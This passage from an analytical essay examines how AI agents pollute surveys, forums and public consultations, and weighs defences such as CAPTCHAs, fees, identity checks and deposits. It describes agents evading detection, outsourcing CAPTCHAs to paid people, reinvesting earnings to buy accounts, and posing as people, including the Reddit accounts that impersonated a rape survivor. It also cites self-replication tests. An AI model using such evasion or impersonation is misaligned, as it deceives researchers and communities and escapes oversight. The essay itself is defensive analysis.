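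The respondents who failed the tests changed the survey's results. The last question was how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and the average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk, compared with 0.86 in person. After Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. The higher ratings didn't necessarily come from agents, since people who cheat with a chatbot may sincerely think it is acceptable.

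### People who look like bots

Researchers have mistaken people for bots before. A 2022 paper concluded that fewer than 3% of the responses in its Mechanical Turk sample came from humans. Litman and colleagues showed respondents whose accounts had a history of bad data pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English. The respondents gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for eggplant, 96% of the time. The researchers then interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found people living abroad who wanted the money and often spoke little English.

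These workers can compete with agents on price, as they do in the CAPTCHA market. At the 2010 CAPTCHA wage of 30 cents an hour, the labour for an eight-minute survey would cost 4 cents, slightly less than Westwood's agent.

Ordinary panel members may also ask a chatbot for help, which doesn't distort the count of people but makes their answers unreliable. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people and found chatbot-assisted answers in under 10% of cases on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. It found no agents operating a browser. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. People also copy text for other reasons, so this figure doesn't measure AI use.

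The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), found much less AI assistance, in about 1% of 712,930 Prolific submissions. A small group of workers accounted for much of it. Researchers almost always paid for the AI-assisted submissions.

Xu and Malkin found that measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced chatbot use but didn't necessarily improve the answers. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing bad respondents afterwards generally made polls better, but that no single method consistently solved the problem.

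### Nine agents and their costs

Agents have also become easier to set up. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents complete a survey about AI 40 times each and compared these 360 runs with the answers of 3,242 people from Prolific. Three agents used models that anyone can download and run on a home computer for only the cost of electricity. The most expensive commercial agent cost $1.81 per survey. The comparison left out another agent because it refused to complete the survey on ethical grounds.

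No single check caught all nine agents. Cloudflare's screening caught none of the 360 runs, and a checkbox invisible to people caught about 59%. However, each agent had at least one check that it failed in all 40 of its runs. Five always followed an instruction hidden from people, two always failed reCAPTCHA v3 and two always tried to paste text. Together, those three checks would have caught every run, though the paste check might also have flagged many honest people.

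Free-text answers separated agents from people best. In the survey, respondents wrote down what they associated with AI and explained how they had rated their own expertise. The researchers used a language model to turn each piece of text into 1,024 numbers, then measured the distance between the average person and the average run of each agent:

D = √Σ (μₕ − μₛ)² / σ²

μₕ and μₛ are the average values of one of the numbers for people and for the agent, σ² is that number's variance, and Σ sums over all 1,024 numbers. The median distance was 21.1 for the downloadable models and 16.0 for the fully commercial agents.

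This measure exaggerates the advantage of text, because it adds up differences across 1,024 numbers for a written answer but uses only one for a rating or a response time. A distance of 21 means that people and agents were typically about two thirds of a standard deviation apart on each of those 1,024 numbers. The difference is still real, since the average of 40 randomly chosen people would be only about 5 away from the average person. These distances compare groups, so they don't show how often a filter would misjudge an individual's answer.

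The agents also used models that are now old and weren't trained to write like survey respondents. Better models may already write answers that are harder to distinguish from people's.

### Does low pay keep agents away?

Surveys may attract few agents because they pay too little to justify the cost of an agent and the risk of detection. Rilla and colleagues think downloadable models weaken this argument, but running an agent was already cheap. Completing a survey with one of these models cost 1 to 3 cents, assuming their computer used 800 watts and electricity cost 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The two cheapest set-ups that used commercial services cost 4 to 5 cents per survey, about the same as Westwood's agent in 2025. The effort of building an agent has fallen more, because software that connects a model to a browser is now available ready-made.

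An operator also has to get accounts and replace any the platform closes. Rilla and colleagues paid people £0.75, about $1. The table applies the break-even formula to a $1 survey, assuming the platform withholds the payment and closes the account when it catches an agent.

| Type of agent | Cost per survey | Break-even account price if 10% of surveys are caught | Break-even account price if 50% are caught |
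|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable model | About 3 cents | $8.70 | 94 cents |
| Subscription agent | 50 cents | $4.00 | Nothing |
| Most expensive agent | $1.81 | Loses money | Loses money |

Cheap agents therefore make good detection more important. If a platform catches half of all agent-completed surveys, an agent that costs 50 cents per survey makes no profit even with free accounts. An agent that costs 3 cents per survey still makes money unless an account costs more than 94 cents. With free accounts, the 3-cent agent loses money only if the platform catches more than 97% of the surveys it completes.

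Detection might be that good, since commercial agents working without human help always failed at least one of Zhang and colleagues' tests. But operators lose money only if researchers include such tests and refuse to pay those who fail. If researchers approve agents' work as readily as they approve AI-assisted work on Prolific, operators risk losing much less pay than is assumed in the table.

Low pay also can't explain the differences between platforms. An agent costs the same to run on Prolific as on Mechanical Turk, but respondents on Mechanical Turk were almost seven times as likely to fail a test. Platforms also differ in who can open an account and how quickly they remove bad accounts, which seems a better explanation. Zhang and colleagues checked how the platforms with low failure rates enrol people and thought these procedures would make it hard to launch many agents.

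The $6.23 agent was too expensive to be profitable, but it would break even on a $1 survey if its running cost fell by about 84%. Its designer could also practise on the survey repeatedly beforehand. Most operators would find that harder, because they usually see a survey only when it pays. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep changing their tests.

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Illinois have registered a trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, that could test the argument about pay directly. They plan to measure how payments and bonuses affect the number of bots and how much human workers use chatbots. The trial should end on 31 December 2026.

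### Checking the people on a panel

Panels now check people when they join and afterwards. In *The AI agent debate in online research* (2026), Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, describes "bank-grade ID verification", more than 50 screening checks and software that looks for agents during surveys. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) lists a phone number from a major carrier, a match with public records, and checks on location and whether answers stay consistent over time. Rothschild and colleagues say that platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch also track each member's devices and behaviour from one survey to the next.

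A lasting identity gives honest members a reason not to use agents, as in Friedman and Resnick's model. Suppose a member expects to earn another $1,000 from a panel and couldn't rejoin after a ban. If using an agent to complete a survey carries a 1% risk of a ban, the expected loss is $10, far more than the survey pays. This may largely explain why panels that check identities attract fewer agents, even though a member could easily run one.

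However, this threat wouldn't deter someone who lends out an identity and never planned to take surveys, like many of Idena's recruits. Litman found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook. Westwood notes that checking people's identities before a survey raises privacy concerns, especially when the questions are sensitive, and still can't guarantee who completes the survey.

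Prolific promises to refund researchers twice the cost of any response from a detected agent. This gives the company a reason to keep agents out, but researchers get nothing for agents that nobody detects. Better screening doesn't necessarily make research more expensive. Bradley reports that a respondent who met a 90% quality threshold cost $8.26 on panels that recruit their own members, as Prolific does, and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other panels. The quality measures mainly assessed how carefully people answered.

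Westwood wants panels to disclose how often they recheck identities, how many surveys they let members take, and whether researchers have reported a member for using AI. For research that needs more certainty, he recommends inviting people at randomly chosen postal addresses. This makes recruitment slower and usually more expensive, but operators can't volunteer for the survey, no matter how many accounts they have. Someone who is invited could still ask an agent to fill in the answers.

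## What changes when agents have money of their own?

Software can now hold and spend money, so a person no longer has to decide whether to pay each fee. For example, an agent that completes paid surveys earns money for its operator. If the operator left that money with the agent, the agent could use it to buy its next account.

### Whose money it is

A user or developer usually puts a small sum into a digital wallet, and the agent spends it as it works, with nobody approving each purchase. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions. In the third quarter of 2026, the median wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025. Around 90% of the active wallets that met Chainalysis's criteria received another deposit within 30 days.

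Companies give agents budgets too. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* describes agents that book travel, reorder stock and buy computing power for businesses. Computerworld (2026) reports that since about the start of May 2026, an agent has been able to open a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription and register a domain once a person has accepted Cloudflare's terms. Public payment records can't be used to tell how common company budgets are, because a company's wallet looks the same as a hobbyist's and payments by card or invoice don't appear.

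An agent that earns money and keeps it is probably much rarer. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a running count of agent payments, reported that by late 2026 agents had paid each other about $1.0 million in total. It also recorded 413,569 jobs that agents had done for one another on one network. These figures show only that money reached an agent's wallet. If the owner can empty that wallet at any time, the agent has no savings of its own. Agents with savings of their own may still be mostly hypothetical.

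### How x402 works

Most of the available figures concern x402, a payment system that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a response that the web's designers reserved for websites without giving it a standard use.

Suppose an agent wants a weather report that costs a tenth of a cent. It requests the report, and the site replies with code 402 and the price. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and sends it with a second request. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and records the transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger of payments. The site then sends the report. The payment is almost always in USDC, a digital coin worth one dollar. The facilitator pays the ledger's transaction fee, so the agent pays only for the report.

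An agent using x402 doesn't have to go through a checkout designed for people. But Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?* that x402 doesn't require an agent. A simple script can make the same payment. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an x402 payment looks like any other authorised USDC transfer on the ledger.

### Who is paying whom

By the third quarter of 2026, Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced where the money went in 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. They sorted the payments by what they could prove from the ledger.

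| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed loop | 21% | 54% |
| To another wallet in the same linked group | 64% | 17% |
| To a wallet outside any group they could identify | 15% | 29% |

One operator gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money it received to the original funder. Facilitators covered the transaction fees, so this cost the operator almost nothing. Ling and colleagues calculate that anyone could reproduce the entire count of 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each.

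This is in effect a Sybil attack on a count of payments. It also makes Chainalysis's figure for repeat deposits harder to interpret, because an operator refilling its own wallets would look much like a developer paying for ongoing work.

Genuine trade on Base could be anywhere from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure counts payments to services in the main public directory from wallets with no known link to those services. Only 249 of the 811 seller addresses found through the directory's listings had ever earned at least $10.

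Hodge tried to separate payments by agents from payments by scripts. Across three blockchains, x402 had carried about $52.7 million since May 2025. After Hodge removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or $154,000 to $1.9 million, looked like spending by agents. The strict test behind the lower figure may miss some agents, because an agent that keeps paying one service the same price looks like a script.

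Hodge estimates that agents spent roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. That is tiny for an economy, but it could pay for many accounts on a forum. At the $1 that X charged new accounts in its trial, $11,000 would pay for 11,000 of them.

### A fee becomes an ordinary expense

Giving an agent a wallet leaves the break-even price unchanged, because an operator could always pay a fee on the agent's behalf. But the agent can now pay without anyone having to notice the charge and approve it. Hodge writes that these payments have no point at which to insert checks such as a confirmation step or a review queue. The sums are also too small to trigger most checks on large transfers.

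Cheap payments help channel owners by making it practical to charge for each comment, a fee that works even when agents go undetected. This was hard with cards, because processing a payment of a few cents can cost more than the payment itself. With x402, a forum could charge 1 cent a comment. The invented operator from earlier sections, who makes 0.9 cents per comment before such a fee, would then lose 0.1 cents on each.

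However, an agent with a wallet can pay that cent immediately, while most people would first have to set up a wallet and buy digital coins. The forum could avoid this by letting people buy 100 comments at a time with a card.

When an agent is trying to finish a task rather than make a profit, the main limit on its spending is its allowance. With $10, it can buy 11 accounts at 90 cents each, but only two at $5 each. A spending limit that users set to protect themselves therefore also protects the sites the agent visits.

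An agent that keeps its earnings can reinvest them. Suppose it starts with $30 and buys 100 accounts at 30 cents each. If the forum removes 1% of accounts after each comment, the first 100 accounts earn $90, which buys 300 more. Those 300 earn enough to buy 900. If the forum removes 10%, the first 100 accounts earn only $9, which buys 30 more, and after two more rounds the agent can afford only two.

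A human operator could do the same, but an agent could do it without a person deciding to expand. That makes it more important to keep the cost of an account above the break-even price. The growth would eventually stop, because the ten-thousandth fake comment is probably worth less than the first.

### Paying people for what it can't do

An agent with money can also hire a person. *HTTP Agent Profile (HAP)* (Dhir, 2025), a proposal for handling agents on the web, lists outsourcing CAPTCHAs to people among the ways sophisticated agents evade detection. The prices in earlier sections are well within a small allowance: half a cent or less for a solved CAPTCHA, about 26 cents for an American phone verification, and about 18 cents for 15 minutes of an Indonesian Idena member's time.

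An agent with money may find it harder to recruit people to verify accounts than to pay them. Even Idena's largest operators seem to have controlled a few thousand accounts at most. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare stresses that agents never tire and can work in parallel. Both traits would help an agent recruit. But strangers may not trust an agent to pay them, and a worker who has verified an account may keep it instead of handing it over.

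Identity checks were once an obvious reason for an agent to need human help. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, tested seven models on the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet, including getting money and computing power. It used simulated services where possible. The models were good at navigating websites that rent out computers and at handling cryptocurrency. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at a simulated identity check of the kind banks use.

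The AI Security Institute concluded that models without human help would struggle to use the traditional financial system. But it expected them to do much better soon on the identity check in its tests, because image generators had improved since then.

Later evidence, which doesn't include a repeat of that test, suggests that the barrier has weakened. DiResta noted that AI-generated images of documents can pass some upload checks. The agent in AISI's exercise invented several people, but the exercise wasn't designed to test identity checks, so it doesn't show how often a current model would pass one.

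Agents also have less need to pass a bank's checks. On 4 August, Cloudflare (2026) announced wallets that will let agents make x402 payments within set limits. The wallets can carry a verifiable identity, but *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that this is optional.

### What falling running costs change

Agents get cheaper to run as computing gets cheaper. Suppose the cost of having an AI model do a given task fell 13-fold.

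A 13-fold fall would cut the invented operator's running cost per comment from 0.1 cent to less than 0.01 cent. At a 1% removal rate, the break-even price of an account would rise from 90 cents to about 99 cents. It could never go above $1, because an average account posts 100 comments that earn 1 cent each. Lower running costs would make little difference to this operator because they are already small compared with its earnings.

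Falling costs matter much more for agents whose skill at avoiding detection makes them expensive. The agent that Zhang and colleagues' tests never caught cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. If that cost fell 13-fold, it would be 48 cents. If the platform then caught 10% of the agent's surveys, an account would be worth buying for anything less than about $4.20.

The same fall would cut Gemini 3 Flash's cost per solved puzzle from 40 cents to 3 cents on the puzzles designed to stop agents. That is about what a person's labour would cost at ten times the 2010 CAPTCHA wage.

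The cost of avoiding detection may not fall as quickly as the cost of doing a fixed task, because a survey company can change its tests. A channel owner who wants agents' running costs to stay high therefore has to keep changing the task.

### From friction to verification

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time. They argue that software can take over any task whose result can be measured, and that the price of the task then falls towards the cost of the computing. Value moves to things that remain scarce, such as reliable evidence to check results against, cryptographic proof of where something came from, and someone who will pay if a result turns out to be wrong.

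This argument suggests that the owner of a human-only channel should move from friction to verification. A site can check a puzzle automatically only if the result is measurable, so a harder puzzle gains the owner time, but agents will eventually solve it cheaply too. The owner would do better to find out where an account comes from and who is accountable for it.

But if verification stays scarce, it will also be expensive. Suppose a moderator earning $20 an hour spends three minutes checking each applicant, so that each check costs $1. An operator could send 10,000 applications at a tenth of a cent each for $10, and the forum would spend $10,000 checking them. If the forum made applicants pay for the check instead, honest ones would also face a $1 fee, which would bring back friction in another form.

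The forum could have an AI model do the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence because AI systems share blind spots. Personhood credentials are a better way to save money. Many sites can rely on one check, so the cost per site is small, but they all depend on how well the issuer did that check.

### Something to lose

Money may also make agents easier to control. A site can ban an agent that has no money, but can't fine it. An agent with a wallet can put down a deposit, as in the earlier forum example, and lose it if it breaks the rules.

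In *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of agents that use blockchains, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that deposits or reputation may be enough to make lower-risk assistants trustworthy. Only two of the 13 technical standards they found specifically for AI agents were final, so the technology is still at an early stage.

A deposit can work even if nobody knows who owns the agent, because the site already has the money. Suppose breaking a rule would earn an agent g, and the site would catch it with probability q. A deposit of D makes this unprofitable if

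q × D > g

An agent with only W dollars can't deposit more than W, so if its chance of getting caught is q, a deposit can't deter misconduct worth more than q × W. For an agent with $10 and a 20% chance of getting caught, that limit is $2. A user who gives an agent only a small allowance for safety also lowers that limit.

Liability could reach further, because the operator may have other assets. But a court or site owner first has to know who the operator is. Hodge notes that owners can register their agents publicly, but most don't, and nobody verifies the claims of those who do. ASPERN recorded payments from 39,843 addresses but could link only 584 of them to a named agent.

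*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) adds that no central authority governs long-running agents on the open internet. Even if an owner could prove that an agent broke the rules, it might be unclear who could stop the agent or make it pay.

An agent with a good reputation also risks its future income if it cheats, as in Gatta and colleagues' model. This deters cheating only if reputation is hard to fake. ASPERN found that ten addresses wrote 38% of 817,827 agent ratings, and that 89% of rated agents had only one rater.

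Deposits are the strongest alternative to verification because they don't require a name. But they still need a way to catch rule-breakers, and on a human-only forum the offence may simply be that the member is an agent, which is much harder to establish than spam. Liability needs both a way to catch rule-breakers and a name, so it depends on the verification it was supposed to replace.

A company can take on the liability instead, much as Prolific does by refunding responses from detected agents. Prolific has a reputation and a business to protect, so it has far more to lose than an agent with $10.

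### A separate entrance for agents

A site could also offer separate access to agents that identify themselves, perhaps for a fee, so that people wouldn't have to deal with checks meant for agents.

This requires a way for agents to identify themselves. Under the system Dhir proposes, the agent's operator creates a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the site uses the public key to confirm which operator it came from. Another agent can't use that operator's name without stealing the key. OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare already sign requests from their platforms, according to Cloudflare.

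In Dhir's proposal, a signed request enters the agents' lane, where the site can reply with code 402 and a price. A person's browser instead presents an anonymous token, which suggests that a human is using a genuine device. A visitor with neither faces the same checks as today. Dhir concedes that an agent that identifies itself and pays can still misbehave, but the site then knows which agent to block. The proposal was one person's draft, which expired in May 2026.

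Cloudflare supports separate treatment for agents and sells tools that let sites charge for access. Its November 2026 post *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* launched an effort to make agents identify both themselves and their users. Rijo reports that sites can already act against one abusive user without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. Cloudflare also argues that blocking all such agents "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic". That may be true for a shop, which would turn away customers by blocking agents, but a forum for human conversation isn't trying to attract agents.

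Small operators may also find the entrance hard to use. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that operators must apply and generate enough traffic to join Cloudflare's list of trusted agents, and that Cloudflare removes those whose traffic goes quiet. An assistant that one person runs at home would probably not qualify.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a test of whether a visitor at the agents' entrance is really an agent. A signature identifies the sender but doesn't show that an AI model took part, so an operator could sign requests from a simple script. Under the proposal, visitors would get a long passage and a question that a model can answer but a simple script shouldn't be able to. Eight models answered 96.5% of these questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. At $1 per million tokens,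 that would cost about 0.16 cents.

This test could keep simple scripts out of a channel meant for agents, but it can't protect a human-only channel, because an agent posing as a person won't take it.

### Which agents would use it?

An agent has a reason to identify itself if it gets more that way than by pretending to be human. Suppose access is worth a to an agent that identifies itself and h to one that passes for a person. If pretending costs s, the agent does better at its own entrance when the price there is below

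s − (h − a)

A program that only wants to read a page gets the same information whether it pretends to be human or identifies itself as an agent, so h equals a. If pretending costs 0.3 cents a page, the program will identify itself at any price below that. But a petition signature might be worth $1 to an agent if it seems to come from a citizen, and nothing if it is labeled as an agent's. If pretending costs 10 cents, the formula gives −90 cents, so the petition's owner would have to pay the agent more than 90 cents to identify itself.

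Cloudflare describes a similar split between operators who identify themselves because they value reliable access and those who avoid doing so because they expect sites to block them, want anonymity or act on behalf of end users. On most human-only channels, the agents that cause the most trouble belong to operators in the second group.

Even so, a separate entrance can draw honest agents away from the human one. On the site from the section on detection, 1,000 of 20,000 visitors are agents, and the detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. If 900 agents start using their own entrance, the detector flags 95 agents instead of 950. But it still flags 190 people, so the share of flagged visitors who are agents drops from 83% to 33%, and most flags are now wrong.

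The owner could make the detector less strict so that it wrongly flags fewer people. But the 100 remaining agents have chosen to pretend to be human, so they are probably harder to catch than the 900 that left.

The entrance is most useful for an honest assistant on a channel meant to produce a fair count. Dhir would let an assistant present its own signature and its user's human token. A consultation could then accept the comment, label it as written with an agent and count it once, provided the token also showed that the user hadn't already commented. World's AgentKit can provide that kind of proof. A forum that bans agents could use the signature to turn the assistant away, but the user could avoid this by running an assistant that doesn't sign its requests.

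## Which defence suits which channel?

A consultation can accept comments from an honest AI assistant as long as each person counts once. Operators who invent people do much more damage. In 2017 the US communications regulator asked for comments on its rules for internet providers and received more than 22 million. *Problems*, a collection of public evidence from not.bot, a company that sells identity checks, reports that the New York Attorney General later found almost 18 million of them were fake. The broadband industry had funded more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, which were sent under real people's stolen names. About 9.3 million on the other side used invented identities.

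A smaller case makes the defences easier to compare. Suppose a town plans to move its bus stops out of the centre, and 5,000 real people comment, 2,750 against the plan and 2,250 for it. An operator wants to add 1,000 false comments in favour. If they all get in, a 55% majority against the plan becomes a 54% majority for it.

| Defence | Operator's bill for 1,000 false comments | What the 5,000 people bear |
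|---|---|---|
| Picture CAPTCHA | At most $5 | 21 to 44 hours of their time in total |
| British phone number | About $100 | Giving the town a number, and exclusion for anyone without one |
| Japanese phone number | $4,930 | Giving the town a number, which may be linked to photo ID |
| $1 fee | $1,000 | $5,000 in total, and exclusion for anyone who can't pay online |
| World ID | $500 to $30,000 | An iris scan, which very few of them will have had |

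The World ID range is wide because CoinGape reports accounts on offer for 50 cents, while Gizmodo reported a price of $30 in 2023.

These are list prices, and they leave out failed attempts and comments that officials remove. If the operator wants N false comments to survive until the count, the bill is

N × c / (s × (1 − x))

where c is the list price, s the share of attempts that succeed and x the share of false comments that officials remove. With British numbers, a success rate of 21% and half the comments removed, the bill rises from $100 to about $950. That is still very little for a developer who wants the land under the bus stops.

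### What the checks cost real people

The hours in the table come from *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,400 people solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs. Picture tests took 15 to 32 seconds. At $20 an hour, the town's residents would give up $420 to $890 worth of time to cost the operator $5. A checkbox without pictures took a median of 3.7 seconds, or about five hours for all 5,000 residents. In *Dazed & Confused*, 40% of participants found the picture version annoying, compared with fewer than 10% for the checkbox.

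Some people give up when faced with CAPTCHAs. In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) didn't finish. The rate would probably be far lower in a consultation, because the study's participants were paid workers who faced a series of CAPTCHAs and could move on to another job. But if a single CAPTCHA made even 3% of the town's respondents give up, the town would lose 150 people.

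People with impaired vision would be overrepresented among the 150. *ThermoCAPTCHA*, which promotes a rival test, reports that ordinary users got a common CAPTCHA right on 82.5% of attempts, while visually impaired users managed 71% with their glasses on and 48% without them. People who can't see the screen at all are worse off. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) explains that screen readers, which turn a page into speech or braille, can't interpret distorted text or picture puzzles. Audio versions exist, but they are a barrier for people who are deaf or hard of hearing.

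Screen-reader users have complained about this for years. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*, 1,539 of them ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic item on the web, by a notable margin. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from the summer of 2026, had 1,780 respondents, of whom 115 were blind and also deaf or hard of hearing. Many of these people could probably use neither the visual nor the audio version of a CAPTCHA.

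In the bus-stop consultation, the people most likely to fail the check may also have the most reason to object. If 500 opponents gave up, the result would be a tie at 2,250 each, and adding 500 fake supporters would also produce a tie. A town that considers only how many fakes it keeps out could therefore distort the result as much as the fakes would have.

Phone numbers are less trouble for most people, but ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) puts ownership in low-income economies at only 53% of people aged 10 and over. People who comment online are more likely than others to own a phone, so a consultation there would lose fewer than 47% of its respondents. But some people go online with a relative's phone, and a limit of one comment per number would give that family one comment between them.

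The town could raise the operator's costs by refusing the cheapest kinds of phone number, but this can shut out people who rely on them. In 2022 the games company Blizzard required a phone number from players of *Overwatch 2* and refused prepaid and internet-based numbers, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Overwatch 2 locks out players with pre-paid phone plans*. Windows Central's *Overwatch 2's phone requirement means it's not free-to-play after all* reported that one player who couldn't afford a phone contract felt "too poor to play a game". It also mentioned widespread reports that some prepaid numbers worked anyway. Blizzard later accepted some prepaid services, but not all.

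A fee per comment costs the 5,000 people five times as much in total as it costs the operator. Some authorities already charge one. Fingal County Council's *Planning Application Observations Submission* sets a €20 fee for commenting on a planning application in its part of Ireland, and the council doesn't validate a comment until it receives the money. At that price, the operator would pay €20,000 for 1,000 false comments, and the 5,000 people would pay €100,000 for their honest ones. The fee would take half the money of someone with €40 left until payday, but a property developer would hardly notice it.

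Estates Gazette reports that the European Commission took Ireland to court over fees for commenting, arguing that the opinions of people who couldn't pay were ignored. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2006. According to Ecolex, a database of environmental law, the court accepted that a fee could be high enough to obstruct the right to take part, but found that €20 to a local authority and €45 on appeal were not that high. Village Magazine opposes any charge, citing a 2015 United Nations guide that recommends letting people comment "free of charge", though the guide isn't binding. The judgment was about access, so it isn't evidence that a €20 fee keeps out fake comments.

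Requiring a World ID would exclude far more people than any of these. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman's World expanded its human verification platform with new integrations* (2026) reports about 1.1 million enrolled users in North America. If the town were in North America and its respondents were typical, fewer than 20 of the 5,000 would have a World ID. The rest would have to find an Orb and have their irises scanned before they could comment. Checking official documents would exclude fewer people, but about 850 million people have none, according to a World Bank estimate cited by not.bot.

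A check that people hardly notice may still collect information about them. Google's reCAPTCHA collects details of a visitor's device and software and sends them to Google. In 2023, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined two companies partly because they used reCAPTCHA without telling users or getting their consent. CNIL's *Geolocation of rental scooters* announced a fine of €125,000 for Cityscoot, and CNIL's *Electronic payment* announced one of €105,000 for NS Cards France, where the CAPTCHA potentially affected 700,000 account holders. Both fines were mainly for other practices. Cityscoot had recorded its scooters' positions every 30 seconds, and NS Cards France had kept account data indefinitely and stored passwords badly. Still, a French town that used reCAPTCHA would have to ask users for permission first and offer another way in to anyone who refused.

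Courts and regulators have objected to World's payments for iris scans. EPIC, an American privacy group, quotes a bus terminal worker in Nairobi who had heard there was money to be made at an Orb booth and said "right now life isn't easy".

### When a second check helps

Every defence in the table has an obvious weakness, so the town may want to use two. Suppose it requires everyone to pass two checks, each of which stops 90% of fakes and wrongly refuses 2% of people.

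| Checks | Fakes admitted, out of 1,000 | People refused, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 100 | 100 |
| Two checks with unrelated errors | 10 | 198 |
| Two checks that miss the same fakes | 100 | Up to 200 |

The second check catches 90 of the 100 fakes that got past the first if the two checks' errors are unrelated. If both checks miss the same fakes, it catches none but may still refuse another hundred people.

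Different checks often miss the same fakes. In experiments by Ousat and colleagues, the same trusted browser and account satisfied several defences, so those defences failed together. A text-message code and a social network login may also depend on the same SIM card, so they may not be separate evidence.

Adding a second price to the first can also achieve little. A CAPTCHA on top of a British phone number raises the operator's bill from $100 to $105 at most, and the residents still spend their 21 to 44 hours. Combining a fee with a detector works better, because the operator has to pay again after each removal.

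Personhood credentials and live face checks both fail if the operator hires real people to pass them. Reviewing the comments might still help, because a thousand hired people may all comment on the same evening or make the same odd mistake about the plan. The operator can easily vary the wording with AI, so I wouldn't rely on the text alone.

Letting people choose between checks excludes only those who can't manage any of them, but an agent's operator will pick the cheapest. If the town accepts either a $1 payment or a British phone number, a false comment costs only the 10 cents for the number. The alternative for people without a phone should therefore be something that software can't do in bulk, such as showing a document at the library. Checking 500 residents this way would cost the town $500 if each check took three minutes of a $20-an-hour employee's time. Residents who can't travel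 would need a home visit or another arrangement, which would cost more.

### Five channels

The right combination of defences depends mainly on how much one account is worth to an agent operator and on whether the channel owner has to count each person only once.

| Channel | Value of one account | Count each person once? | Defences that fit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Usually low | No | Low visibility for newcomers, detection over weeks, moderators | A patient agent |
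| Vote or consultation | Can be very high | Yes | One credential per person, with a staffed alternative | Hired or borrowed identities |
| Inbox | Tiny for spam, high for targeted fraud | No | Free entry for known senders, deposits from strangers | Fraud that earns more than the deposit |
| Ticket sale | Often tens of dollars | Yes, per event | One entry per person in a draw, names on tickets | Hired entrants and slower entry |
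| Dating service | High | Usually | Live face check, then continued detection | A real person whose agent writes the messages |

**Forum.** Researchers from the University of Zurich ran 34 AI-operated accounts in a Reddit debating forum from November 2024 to March 2025. According to not.bot, the accounts posted 1,783 comments, in some cases posing as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, and the moderators found out only when the researchers told them. A $1 fee per account would have cost the researchers $34. Hiding each account's first 50 comments would have been a stronger defence. The accounts averaged 52 comments each, so if they had all posted the same number, readers would have seen only 83 of the 1,783. But the researchers could have got around this rule by posting for longer, as a patient agent would.

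A forum also has to decide how much software help to allow. In the 2026 WebAIM survey, 40.6% of screen-reader users said they commonly used AI for guidance through online tasks. A detector that removes everyone whose browser shows signs of AI could remove some of these users, even if they write every word themselves. It makes more sense for moderators to check whether a person wrote the comment than whether a person submitted it.

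**Vote or consultation.** Checking names against a public register wouldn't have stopped the American comments sent under real people's names. The town needs evidence that the named person agreed to comment, such as a national digital identity, once enough residents have one. Officials read comments for their arguments as well as counting them, and a good argument about wheelchair access is just as good from an unverified sender. So the town could read every comment but count only the verified ones. A flood of unverified comments would then take time to read but wouldn't change the totals.

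If the town mainly wants to know what residents think, it would do better to survey randomly chosen addresses, as Westwood recommends for research. A binding vote is harder because an unverified ballot can't count. That is a strong reason to keep polling stations or postal voting for people who can't use the online check. In either case, an operator can still pay residents to lend their identities.

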